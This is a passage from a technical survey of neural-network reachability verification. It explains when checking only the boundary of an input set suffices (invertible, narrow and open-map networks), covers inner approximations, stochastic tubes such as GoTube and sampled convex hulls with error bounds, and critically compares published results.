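For example, the outputs of the network $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ on the unit square range from 0 at the corner (0, 0) to 0.964 at (1, 1). The output at the corner (1, 0) is 0.762, which lies inside this range. Checking such boundary inputs is unnecessary but harmless, as with the cube's shadow in the first section.

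The rank check is much easier than the interval test for invertibility. It is done once for each weight matrix and doesn't depend on the input set. Weight matrices also rarely fail it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, point out that the set of matrices without full rank has measure zero, and that the noise in training makes such matrices unlikely in practice. Pruning can cause a failure, since removing all of a neuron's incoming weights leaves a row of zeros.

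### Classifiers and raw scores

An invertible network followed by a full-rank linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs is also an open map. The boundary check therefore works for an invertible residual network or a neural ODE that ends in a linear classifier of this kind, provided the input set has an interior.

The usual safety property for a classifier is local robustness, meaning that the predicted class stays the same for all inputs near a given one. Lemesle and colleagues define the safe set as all outputs whose largest score belongs to the same class as before. If that class is $c$, this means

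$$y_j - y_c \le 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j,$$

with ties counted as safe. These are half-spaces, so the safe set is convex. With ten classes, the verifier has to bound nine linear functions on the boundary of the input set.

The theorem applies to a classifier's raw scores but not to the probabilities it usually computes from them with the softmax function. These probabilities always add up to 1, so they lie in a flat set with no interior, and the map to them can't be open.

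A safety property can still refer to probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if some set of probabilities is unsafe, every connected piece of the corresponding set of scores contains a whole straight line and is therefore unbounded, as the soundness theorem requires. For example, the boundary check is valid for the requirement that the probability of class $c$ stay above 0.9.

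### Why ReLU needs a separate argument

ReLU is not strictly increasing. It sends the open interval $(-2, -1)$ to the single point 0, which is not an open set. In several dimensions, as Naitzat and colleagues describe, a linear layer can move a whole region to where every coordinate is negative, and ReLU then collapses the region to one point. The open-map theorem therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks.

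However, this collapse alone does not break the boundary check. ReLU maps $[-1, 1]$ to $[0, 1]$ and sends the interior input −0.5 to 0, an endpoint of the output set, but it sends the boundary input −1 there too. The function $|x|$ does break the check, but computing it takes two hidden neurons for one input.

We can prove that the boundary check works for narrow ReLU networks by approximating them with open ones. Let $N$ be a ReLU network with $n$ inputs, arbitrary weights, a linear output layer and no hidden layer wider than $n$.

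1. Add neurons with zero weights until every hidden layer has exactly $n$ neurons. This doesn't change the function.
2. Replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, using a very small slope for negative numbers.
3. Change each hidden weight matrix very slightly to make it invertible. This is always possible, because $W + tI$ is invertible for all but finitely many values of $t$.

The input set $X$ is compact, so small enough changes keep the new network $N_\varepsilon$ within $\varepsilon$ of $N$ everywhere on $X$. The hidden part of $N_\varepsilon$ is one-to-one. For any vector $c$ of length 1, the function $c \cdot N_\varepsilon$ is therefore either open or constant, and in both cases it takes its maximum on the boundary. It follows that

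$$\max_X\, c \cdot N \;\le\; \max_X\, c \cdot N_\varepsilon + \varepsilon \;=\; \max_{\partial X}\, c \cdot N_\varepsilon + \varepsilon \;\le\; \max_{\partial X}\, c \cdot N + 2\varepsilon.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, every linear function of the output takes its maximum over $X$ on the boundary of $X$. The boundary check is therefore valid for every closed convex safe set.

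The same conclusion follows from a theorem that Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) prove in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*. A decision region is the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class. The theorem states that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region is unbounded. It covers ReLU and strictly monotonic activation functions.

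To apply it here, suppose the safe set requires $c \cdot N(x) \le d$, and treat $c \cdot N(x)$ and the constant $d$ as the scores of two classes. If an interior input is unsafe, it lies in the first class's decision region. The piece of the region around it is unbounded, so it must leave $X$ somewhere, and the point where it crosses the boundary of $X$ is an unsafe boundary input. (This uses two output scores, so it needs at least two inputs. With one input and one neuron per layer, the network never changes direction, and the result is immediate.)

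The limit argument isn't new either, since Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, uses nearly the same approximation to show that every piece of the set of inputs with a given output value is unbounded. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) gives another proof of the result for ReLU networks with a single output.

### Dropping the rank check

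The limit argument also extends to other closed safe sets if every piece of the complement is unbounded and the network has no more outputs than inputs. This extension is derived from the key lemma and is not a published theorem.

Suppose all boundary inputs are safe but some interior input $x$ has an unsafe output. Then a path leads from $N(x)$ through unsafe points to a point far outside the range of the network. The path and the set of boundary outputs are both compact, so there is a gap between them. Choose an open network $N_\varepsilon$ that differs from $N$ by less than half this gap. The path, together with a small ball around $N(x)$, still contains no boundary outputs of $N_\varepsilon$. But it contains $N_\varepsilon(x)$, so by the lemma $N_\varepsilon$ must reach every point on the path, including the far end, which is impossible.

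Neither version of the limit argument assumes full rank, so a user who only wants to check a closed safe set can skip the rank check. A layer can be wider than the one before it, as long as no layer is wider than the input, so a network with layers of 5, 3, 5 and 2 neurons qualifies.

A similar issue arises when a program computes tanh with few digits. In the 16-bit format that Naitzat and colleagues consider, tanh rounds to exactly 1 when it is within $2^{-9}$ of 1, which happens for all inputs above about 3.5. The computed function is flat there, like ReLU for negative inputs. The safety margin for rounding errors described earlier covers this case.

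### Skip connections count towards the width

A residual block can be wider than it looks. The block

$$x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$$

has one input and a single hidden neuron, but it folds the line at 0. On $[-1, 1]$, both boundary inputs have the output −1, so the boundary check would wrongly approve the safe set $[-1.5, -0.5]$, even though the input 0 has the output 0.

The skip connection carries $x$ past the hidden neuron, so the block passes on two numbers there instead of one. According to *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018), long chains of such blocks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whereas fully connected ReLU networks of width $n$ or less can't. The results in this section therefore don't cover ordinary residual networks. Residual blocks with Lipschitz constant $L < 1$ are still safe to use because they are invertible.

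### The price of staying narrow

Like invertible networks, narrow ones can't completely surround one class with another, because every piece of a decision region is unbounded.

Beise and colleagues tested this with points on two concentric spheres in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. They trained ReLU networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers, each either as wide as the input or one neuron wider, and repeated every combination 100 times. Only networks wider than the input ever classified all the test points correctly. Johnson found the same in two dimensions, where a network with six hidden layers of two neurons each could not enclose the inner class, but one with a single hidden layer of three neurons easily did.

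Nguyen and colleagues prove a stronger restriction for leaky ReLU networks whose layers never widen and whose weights have full rank. Each decision region of such a network is a single connected piece. If a class consists of separate groups, the network must therefore join them by a path through inputs that belong to other classes. They demonstrate this with rotated copies of one handwritten 1. One class contained copies turned 15 to 20 degrees to either side, and the other contained nearly upright copies. The trained network linked the two groups of the first class through images that looked upright, and classified every image along the way with high confidence. They therefore recommend using at least one layer wider than the input, which is the opposite of what the boundary check needs.

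Requiring that layers never widen hardly matters for images. On MNIST and two similar datasets, Beise and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy with layers much narrower than the input. But checking only the boundary saves little computation on images. It saves the most for networks with two or three inputs, which usually need layers wider than the input to be useful. For example, the tanh classifiers in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) use layers of 200 neurons to separate the arms of a spiral in the plane.

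### Starting in the middle of a network

If a network widens at first and then narrows, the verifier can propagate the whole input set through the widening part, enclose the result in a box, and continue with only the facets of that box.

Liang and colleagues demonstrate this on the network with layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 neurons that we met in the section on testing invertibility. The input set is $[-0.5, 0.5]^2$. Interval arithmetic encloses the values of the first hidden layer in the box

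$$[0.544, 0.849] \times [0.600, 0.748] \times [0.743, 0.930] \times [0.273, 0.364].$$

The remaining layers narrow from four neurons to three to two, and their weight matrices have full rank, so together they form an open map (one that sends open sets to open sets). The verifier propagates each of the box's eight facets separately.

The last row of the following table is a comparison that Liang and colleagues don't make. It comes from applying plain interval arithmetic, with the published weights, to each quarter of the input square:

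| What the verifier propagates | Enclosures | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole box | 1 | [0.895, 1.275] | [−0.290, 0.278] |
| Its eight facets | 8 | [0.904, 1.264] | [−0.266, 0.245] |
| Four quarters of the input square | 4 | [0.938, 1.212] | [−0.190, 0.123] |

Using the facets narrows the first output interval by 5.29% and the second by 10.11%. (The paper gives these figures in the opposite order.) Cutting the input square into quarters narrows the intervals by about 28% and 45%, respectively. It uses half as many enclosures and does not require an open map.

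The facets help so little for two reasons. First, the combined result is only as tight as the loosest enclosures, and here all four limits come from the two facets that fix the fourth neuron. That neuron varies by only 0.091, so fixing it removes very little uncertainty. Second, the box is much too large to begin with, because it is four-dimensional and the two inputs can only produce a two-dimensional surface of hidden values inside it. Propagating the facets gives a better estimate of what the rest of the network does to the box, but it can't recover the precision lost in the first layer.

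### Filling in the boundary between stages

A verifier can also use the boundary for an early, open part of the network and ordinary propagation for the rest. Before switching to ordinary propagation, it has to fill in the region enclosed by the propagated boundary.

For example, suppose the first stage doubles its input, the second takes the absolute value, and the input set is $[-1, 1]$. The first stage is open, so the verifier needs to propagate only −1 and 1, which gives −2 and 2. If it passed just these two points to the second stage, it would compute 2 as the only output. The true output set is $[0, 2]$, because the second stage folds the interval at 0. The verifier must therefore pass on the whole interval $[-2, 2]$.

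If both stages are open, their combination is open, and the verifier can propagate the original boundary through both without adding the interior. Restarting with a new box at a narrow layer may still be worthwhile. A box around the values of a ten-neuron layer has only 20 facets, compared with 100 for a box of 50 inputs, but it loses the dependencies between the ten neurons.

### Tests on six random networks

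Liang and colleagues tested the open-map method on six networks, $N_6$ to $N_{11}$, with random weights. Nearly all the layers they generated met the conditions for an open map. Each input set was a box $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n$. The researchers didn't define any safe sets, so they compared the widths of the output intervals instead of trying to prove a property.

They used three existing tools: interval arithmetic, DeepZ and Verisig 2.0. Verisig is a tool for verifying neural network controllers. It uses Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an interval for the error. They ran all three on the two smallest networks, and using the boundary narrowed the output intervals on average by the following amounts:

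| Network | Layers | $\varepsilon$ | Interval arithmetic | DeepZ | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_6$ | 4-4-3-3-2 | 0.1 | 9% | 10% | 24% |
| $N_6$ | 4-4-3-3-2 | 0.2 | 9% | 13% | 26% |
| $N_6$ | 4-4-3-3-2 | 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 70% |
| $N_7$ | 5-4-4-3-3-2 | 0.1 | 11% | 11% | 81% |
| $N_7$ | 5-4-4-3-3-2 | 0.2 | 11% | 17% | 81% |
| $N_7$ | 5-4-4-3-3-2 | 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 53% |

They tested the four larger networks only with DeepZ, because interval arithmetic was too imprecise for them and Verisig too slow:

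| Network | Layers | Facets of the input box | Smaller $\varepsilon$ | Larger $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_8$ | 50 inputs, narrowing to 10 in 8 steps | 100 | 7% (0.003) | 13% (0.004) |
| $N_9$ | 50 inputs, narrowing to 10 in 10 steps | 100 | 8% (0.003) | 23% (0.004) |
| $N_{10}$ | 80 inputs, narrowing to 60 in 5 steps | 160 | 2% (0.001) | 4% (0.002) |
| $N_{11}$ | 80 inputs, narrowing to 62 in 6 steps | 160 | 3% (0.001) | 6% (0.002) |

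With DeepZ, the gain usually grew with the size of the input set. In each pair of larger networks, the deeper one also gained more. This fits the idea that checking only the boundary helps by limiting errors that build up from layer to layer.

The gains reported in the paper's text are larger than those in its tables. The text gives average reductions of 3% to 25% for interval arithmetic and 25% to 40% for DeepZ, while the averages in the tables are 6% to 11% and 2% to 23%. No single output narrowed by more than 12% with interval arithmetic or 24% with DeepZ.

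The paper gives no running times for these two tools, although checking the boundary means computing between 8 and 160 enclosures instead of one. It also doesn't compare checking the boundary with dividing the whole set into the same number of cells. In the 2-4-3-2 example, a few cells did much better than the facets.

The Verisig results are the hardest to interpret, though they look the most impressive. In five of the six comparisons, Liang and colleagues used polynomials of a lower degree for the boundary than for the whole set. A lower degree makes the computation faster and should normally make the result less precise. They don't report results for the whole set at the lower degree, so we can't separate the effect of using the boundary from that of lowering the degree. The boundary run was faster in three of the six comparisons and slower in the other three. Using the boundary narrowed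 the intervals by 53% but took about twice as long in the only comparison with equal degrees, on $N_7$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

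## Proving that an output is reached, and sampling the boundary

The basic boundary check never returns "Unsafe", but the lemma on connected sets can be used to prove that a network is unsafe. If a connected region contains no outputs of boundary inputs, finding one output in the region proves that every point in it is an output. If part of that region lies outside the safe set, the safety property is false.

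In the small tanh network, for example, numerical evaluation along the edges of the unit square gives outputs that are all more than 0.1 away from the box $[-3.4, -2.8] \times [-0.3, 1.3]$. The centre of the square maps to (−3.14, 0.64), which lies in this box, so every point of the box is an output. A rigorous proof would need enclosures of the edges' outputs instead of numerical evaluation. If the property required the second output to be at least 0, the lower part of the box, where the second output is negative, would disprove it.

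Disproving it takes less computation if we just run the network on the corner (1, 1), which gives −0.58 for the second output. It is harder to find which outputs are certain to occur, and this is the purpose of a set like the box above, called an inner approximation of the reachable set. Ren and colleagues point out that inner approximations can also help plan paths that avoid collisions.

### Building an inner approximation in four steps

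Their tool, BdryReach, computes inner approximations for differential equations. It divides the time span into steps of length $h$ and starts with a zonotope $U_0$ of initial states. At each step, it has a zonotope $U_k$ that consists entirely of reachable states, and it looks for the next one as follows:

1. Extract the facets of $U_k$, and tile them if smaller pieces are needed.
2. Enclose the states reached after time $h$, once from the whole of $U_k$ and once from each piece of its boundary.
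3. Shrink the first enclosure until it no longer meets any of the boundary enclosures.
4. Run the equation backwards for time $h$ from the centre of the shrunken set. If an enclosure of the result lies in $U_k$, accept the shrunken set as $U_{k+1}$.

Suppose an equation doubles every state in one time step and $U_k = [1, 2]$, so the true reachable set is $[2, 4]$. The tool might enclose this set in $[1.8, 4.3]$ and the images of the two endpoints in $[1.95, 2.05]$ and $[3.9, 4.1]$. It cuts out the first small interval and keeps the longer remaining piece. It then does the same with the second, which leaves the points between 2.05 and 3.9. Their centre, 2.975, is the image of about 1.49, which lies in $[1, 2]$, so all these points are reachable.

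The short piece between 4.1 and 4.3 also avoids both endpoint enclosures, but no state in $U_k$ reaches it. Its centre, 4.2, comes from 2.1, which is outside $U_k$, so the fourth step would reject the piece.

In higher dimensions, the third step shortens one generator at a time. Two linear programs find the smallest and largest coefficient of that generator for which the candidate set meets a given boundary enclosure. The tool removes the range between them from [−1, 1] and keeps the longer of the two remaining ranges, minus a small gap. If the overlap covers all of [−1, 1], the tool drops the generator, which leaves fewer facets to process in the next step. The tool starts with the generators most nearly perpendicular to the boundary piece, since shortening those separates the sets with the least loss. The 2016 method by Xue, She and Easwaran instead shrank the whole shape by a single factor.

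A forward run could also complete the proof, in place of the backward run. The lemma requires only one point of the candidate set to be an output, so it would be enough to enclose a single forward trajectory from inside $U_k$ and check that it ends in the candidate set. For an ordinary network, this takes one forward pass and no inverse.

### Accuracy and running times

Ren and colleagues compared BdryReach with the inner-approximation method in CORA on seven models with 2 to 12 state variables. To measure accuracy, they drew a box around 1,000 simulated end states and divided the width of the inner approximation by the width of this box along each axis. The table gives the smallest of these ratios, so higher values are better:

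| Model | Variables | BdryReach: time (s) | BdryReach: ratio | CORA: time (s) | CORA: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectroOsc | 2 | 23.6 | 0.88 | 36.5 | 0.57 |
| Rössler | 3 | 27.7 | 0.76 | 36.6 | 0.78 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 4 | 10.4 | 0.65 | 335.1 | 0.34 |
| Tank6 | 6 | 50.8 | 0.82 | 201.1 | 0.63 |
| Biological system I | 7 | 1.7 | 0.96 | 125.7 | 0.90 |
| Biological system II | 9 | 72.5 | 0.95 | 188.3 | 0.88 |
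| Tank12 | 12 | 235.9 | 0.77 | 1,834.7 | 0.56 |

BdryReach was faster on all seven models and more accurate on six. Over longer time spans, CORA's method failed on every model, while BdryReach still produced results, with ratios between 0.41 and 0.90. Its ratio on Tank12 fell from 0.77 at time 60 to 0.49 at time 100. Some loss over time is unavoidable, because each step starts from the previous inner approximation and can't recover states that an earlier step left out.

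The width ratio makes inner approximations in many dimensions look larger than they are. A set with 0.77 times the true width in all twelve directions would have only about 4% of the true volume.

CORA's method also propagates the boundary of the initial set, so the experiment compares two ways of using the boundary and doesn't show how much using it helps. Part of the speed difference may come from the programming language, since BdryReach uses C++ and CORA runs in MATLAB. None of the seven models is a neural ODE. The method should apply to neural ODEs with tanh activations, since the theory only requires a locally Lipschitz right-hand side, but the paper doesn't test this.

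### Searching the surface of a ball

Enclosing the boundary's outputs always adds some slack. An alternative is to run the model on many boundary inputs and bound how much the output can vary between them.

*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method of this kind called stochastic Lagrangian reachability. The initial states form a ball. At each chosen time, the method looks for the largest distance between the trajectory from the ball's centre and any other trajectory that starts in the ball. An ellipsoid around the centre's state at that time, with this distance as its radius, contains every state reachable at that time. The ellipsoids for successive times form a tube.

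The search only needs to cover the surface of the initial ball, because the flow of the neural ODE is a homeomorphism and therefore maps that surface to the boundary of the reachable set. The state farthest from the centre's trajectory must lie on this boundary, so it comes from the surface.

The method picks a random point on the surface and uses gradient descent to find a nearby starting point whose trajectory ends as far away as possible. It then works out how large an area around each visited point it can skip. Let $m$ be the largest distance found so far, $d(x)$ the distance for the visited point $x$, and $\lambda$ an upper bound on how fast the distance can change per unit of movement on the surface. For a chosen tolerance $\mu > 1$, no point within

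$$r = \frac{\mu m - d(x)}{\lambda}$$

of $x$ can have a distance above $\mu m$. With $m = 2$, $\mu = 1.1$, $d(x) = 1.7$ and $\lambda = 5$, this radius is 0.1. The points on the surface within that radius form a cap.

The method keeps sampling until, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, some cap contains the starting point with the largest distance. In that case, the true largest distance is at most $\mu m$. (The paper's pseudocode returns $m$ as the radius, but its text uses $\mu m$, and the guarantee holds only for $\mu m$.) The probability is over the random choice of samples, so with $\gamma = 0.01$, each run has up to a 1% chance of producing an ellipsoid that is too small, and the output doesn't show whether this has happened.

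The theorem covers one time step. The paper extends it to the whole tube without changing $\gamma$, but the chances of failure can add up over many steps. For a tube with 100 steps, setting $\gamma = 0.0001$ at each step keeps the total chance of failure below 1%. This takes only twice as many samples as $\gamma = 0.01$, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of $1/\gamma$.

The number of samples needed grows steeply with the dimension. If the initial ball has radius 1 and every cap has radius 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 140 samples for 99% confidence in two dimensions, 1,800 in three and 36 billion in ten.

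### GoTube

The 2020 paper reports no experiments to support its claim that the method scales to large neural ODEs. In *GoTube* (2022), Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues implemented the method and found that its running time "blew up" even on Dubins car, a simple model of a steered car. They blame the gradient descent, the computation needed to propagate many initial states, and the interval arithmetic used to compute $\lambda$.

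GoTube, the successor to this method, also samples only the surface, with the same justification. It drops gradient descent, runs many more samples in parallel, and replaces the interval bound $\lambda$ with a statistical bound estimated from the samples. The radius at each time is again $\mu$ times the largest distance found.

On the Dubins car model, the tubes from three deterministic tools grew out of control at about time 20. GoTube kept a tight tube beyond time 40, with 99% confidence and a radius 10% larger than the largest sampled distance. This took 20,000 samples and an hour of computation. Gruenbacher and colleagues also tested a continuous-time recurrent network that balances a pole on a cart. GoTube and one of the deterministic tools produced tubes for it, but the other two deterministic tools failed.

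GoTube gives up some certainty to achieve this. In the earlier method, chance affects only whether the caps cover the worst starting point, and the caps are rigorous. In GoTube, the size of each cap is also a statistical estimate.

### An error bound for sampled outputs

Sampling can also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, take the outputs of finitely many boundary inputs and form their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. They then bound how far this hull can be from the convex hull of the whole reachable set. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

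- The input set $X$ is compact and connected by paths, and its boundary is smooth enough for a ball of radius $r$ to roll along it on both the inside and the outside.
- The map $N$ is continuously differentiable, and its Jacobian has full row rank everywhere. Such a map is called a submersion.
- $N$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, and its Jacobian has Lipschitz constant $H$.
- Every point on the boundary of $X$ is within a distance $\delta$ of a sampled input.

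Then every point of the true hull is within

$$\frac12\left(\frac{L}{r} + H\right)\delta^2$$

of the sampled hull.

Sampling the boundary is enough because every submersion is an open map, even if it has fewer outputs than inputs. The theorem therefore covers tanh networks whose layers never widen and whose weight matrices have full rank, as well as the flows of smooth neural ODEs. It doesn't cover ReLU networks, because they aren't differentiable everywhere.

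The error shrinks with the square of $\delta$ because the image of the boundary is tangent to the edge of the hull wherever the two touch. A sample a short distance from such a point is therefore displaced mostly along the edge and only slightly inwards. The inward distance depends on the curvature of the boundary of $X$, which gives the term $L/r$, and on the curvature of the map, which gives $H$.

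For the unit disc and the identity map, the bound is $\delta^2/2$. With ten evenly spaced samples, the hull is a regular ten-sided polygon, $\delta$ is about 0.313 and the bound is 0.049, which is exactly the largest gap between the polygon's sides and the circle. A simpler bound, $L\delta$, gives 0.313.

### Boxes and the small tanh network

The quadratic bound doesn't apply directly to a box, because a ball rolling inside the box can't reach its corners. One can enclose the box in a slightly larger set with rounded corners, but the small $r$ needed to fit the box closely makes $L/r$ large.

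The simpler bound $L\delta$ has no such problem. Lew and colleagues prove it for any compact input set, as long as the map is Lipschitz and every boundary point of the reachable set is the image of a boundary point of the input set. The small tanh network meets both conditions on the unit square. The interval bounds on the network's Jacobian from the section on testing invertibility give $L \le 4.28$. With 400 evenly spaced samples on the four edges, $\delta$ is 0.005, so every boundary output is within 0.0214 of a sampled one.

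In the samples, the second output reaches about 1.669, which is 0.031 below its upper limit of 1.7. No sampled output comes closer to a limit of the safe set $[-3.85, -1.85] \times [-0.9, 1.7]$. This margin is larger than 0.0214, so the network is safe. The proof takes 400 ordinary forward passes, whereas Liang and colleagues enclosed the outputs of 400 boundary pieces. It works because the network is small and $L$ is easy to bound. For a deep network, a proven bound on $L$ may be so large that the samples would have to be extremely close together.

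### Planning with an uncertain mass

Lew and colleagues apply the quadratic bound to a vehicle, such as a spacecraft with an uncertain payload, that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles while using as little fuel as possible. Its mass is between 30 and 34, and a constant force of unknown direction and size, up to 0.005, pushes it in the plane. The uncertain inputs are the mass and the force's two components, and the outputs are the vehicle's two position coordinates.

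The planner requires the positions for all sampled inputs to stay clear of the obstacles by an extra margin equal to the error bound. For a margin of 0.025, the quadratic bound needs 100 samples, and computing the plan takes about 200 milliseconds on a laptop. The bound $L\delta$ would need 3,300 samples for the same margin, and planning would take more than 25 seconds.

The example involves no neural network, and its equations are simple enough to work out $L$ and $H$ by hand. The paper leaves finding them for general differential equations to future work.

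### What each result guarantees

The methods give different kinds of assurance. For a convex safe set $S$ and a network that meets the conditions of the boundary check, they compare as follows:

| Result of the computation | What follows | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The enclosure of the boundary outputs lies in $S$ | Every output is safe | A tool whose enclosures are rigorous |
| An inner approximation extends outside $S$ | Some output is unsafe | Rigorous enclosures and one confirmed output in the region |
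| The sampled hull, widened by the error bound, lies in $S$ | Every output is safe | Proven Lipschitz constants and a known spacing of the samples |
| A stochastic tube lies in $S$ | Every output is safe, unless the sampling missed the worst case (probability at most $\gamma$) | Random samples and valid caps around them |

The sampled hull needs an error margin because, without one, it always lies inside the true hull and can fit in $S$ even when some outputs don't. If the samples are random instead of evenly spaced, their spacing is also uncertain, so the error bound holds only with some probability.

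The convex hull of sampled outputs isn't an inner approximation either. If the reachable set is a crescent, the hull also covers part of the hollow, which contains no outputs. A hull that extends outside $S$ still disproves safety, because $S$ is convex, so at least one sampled output must lie outside it.
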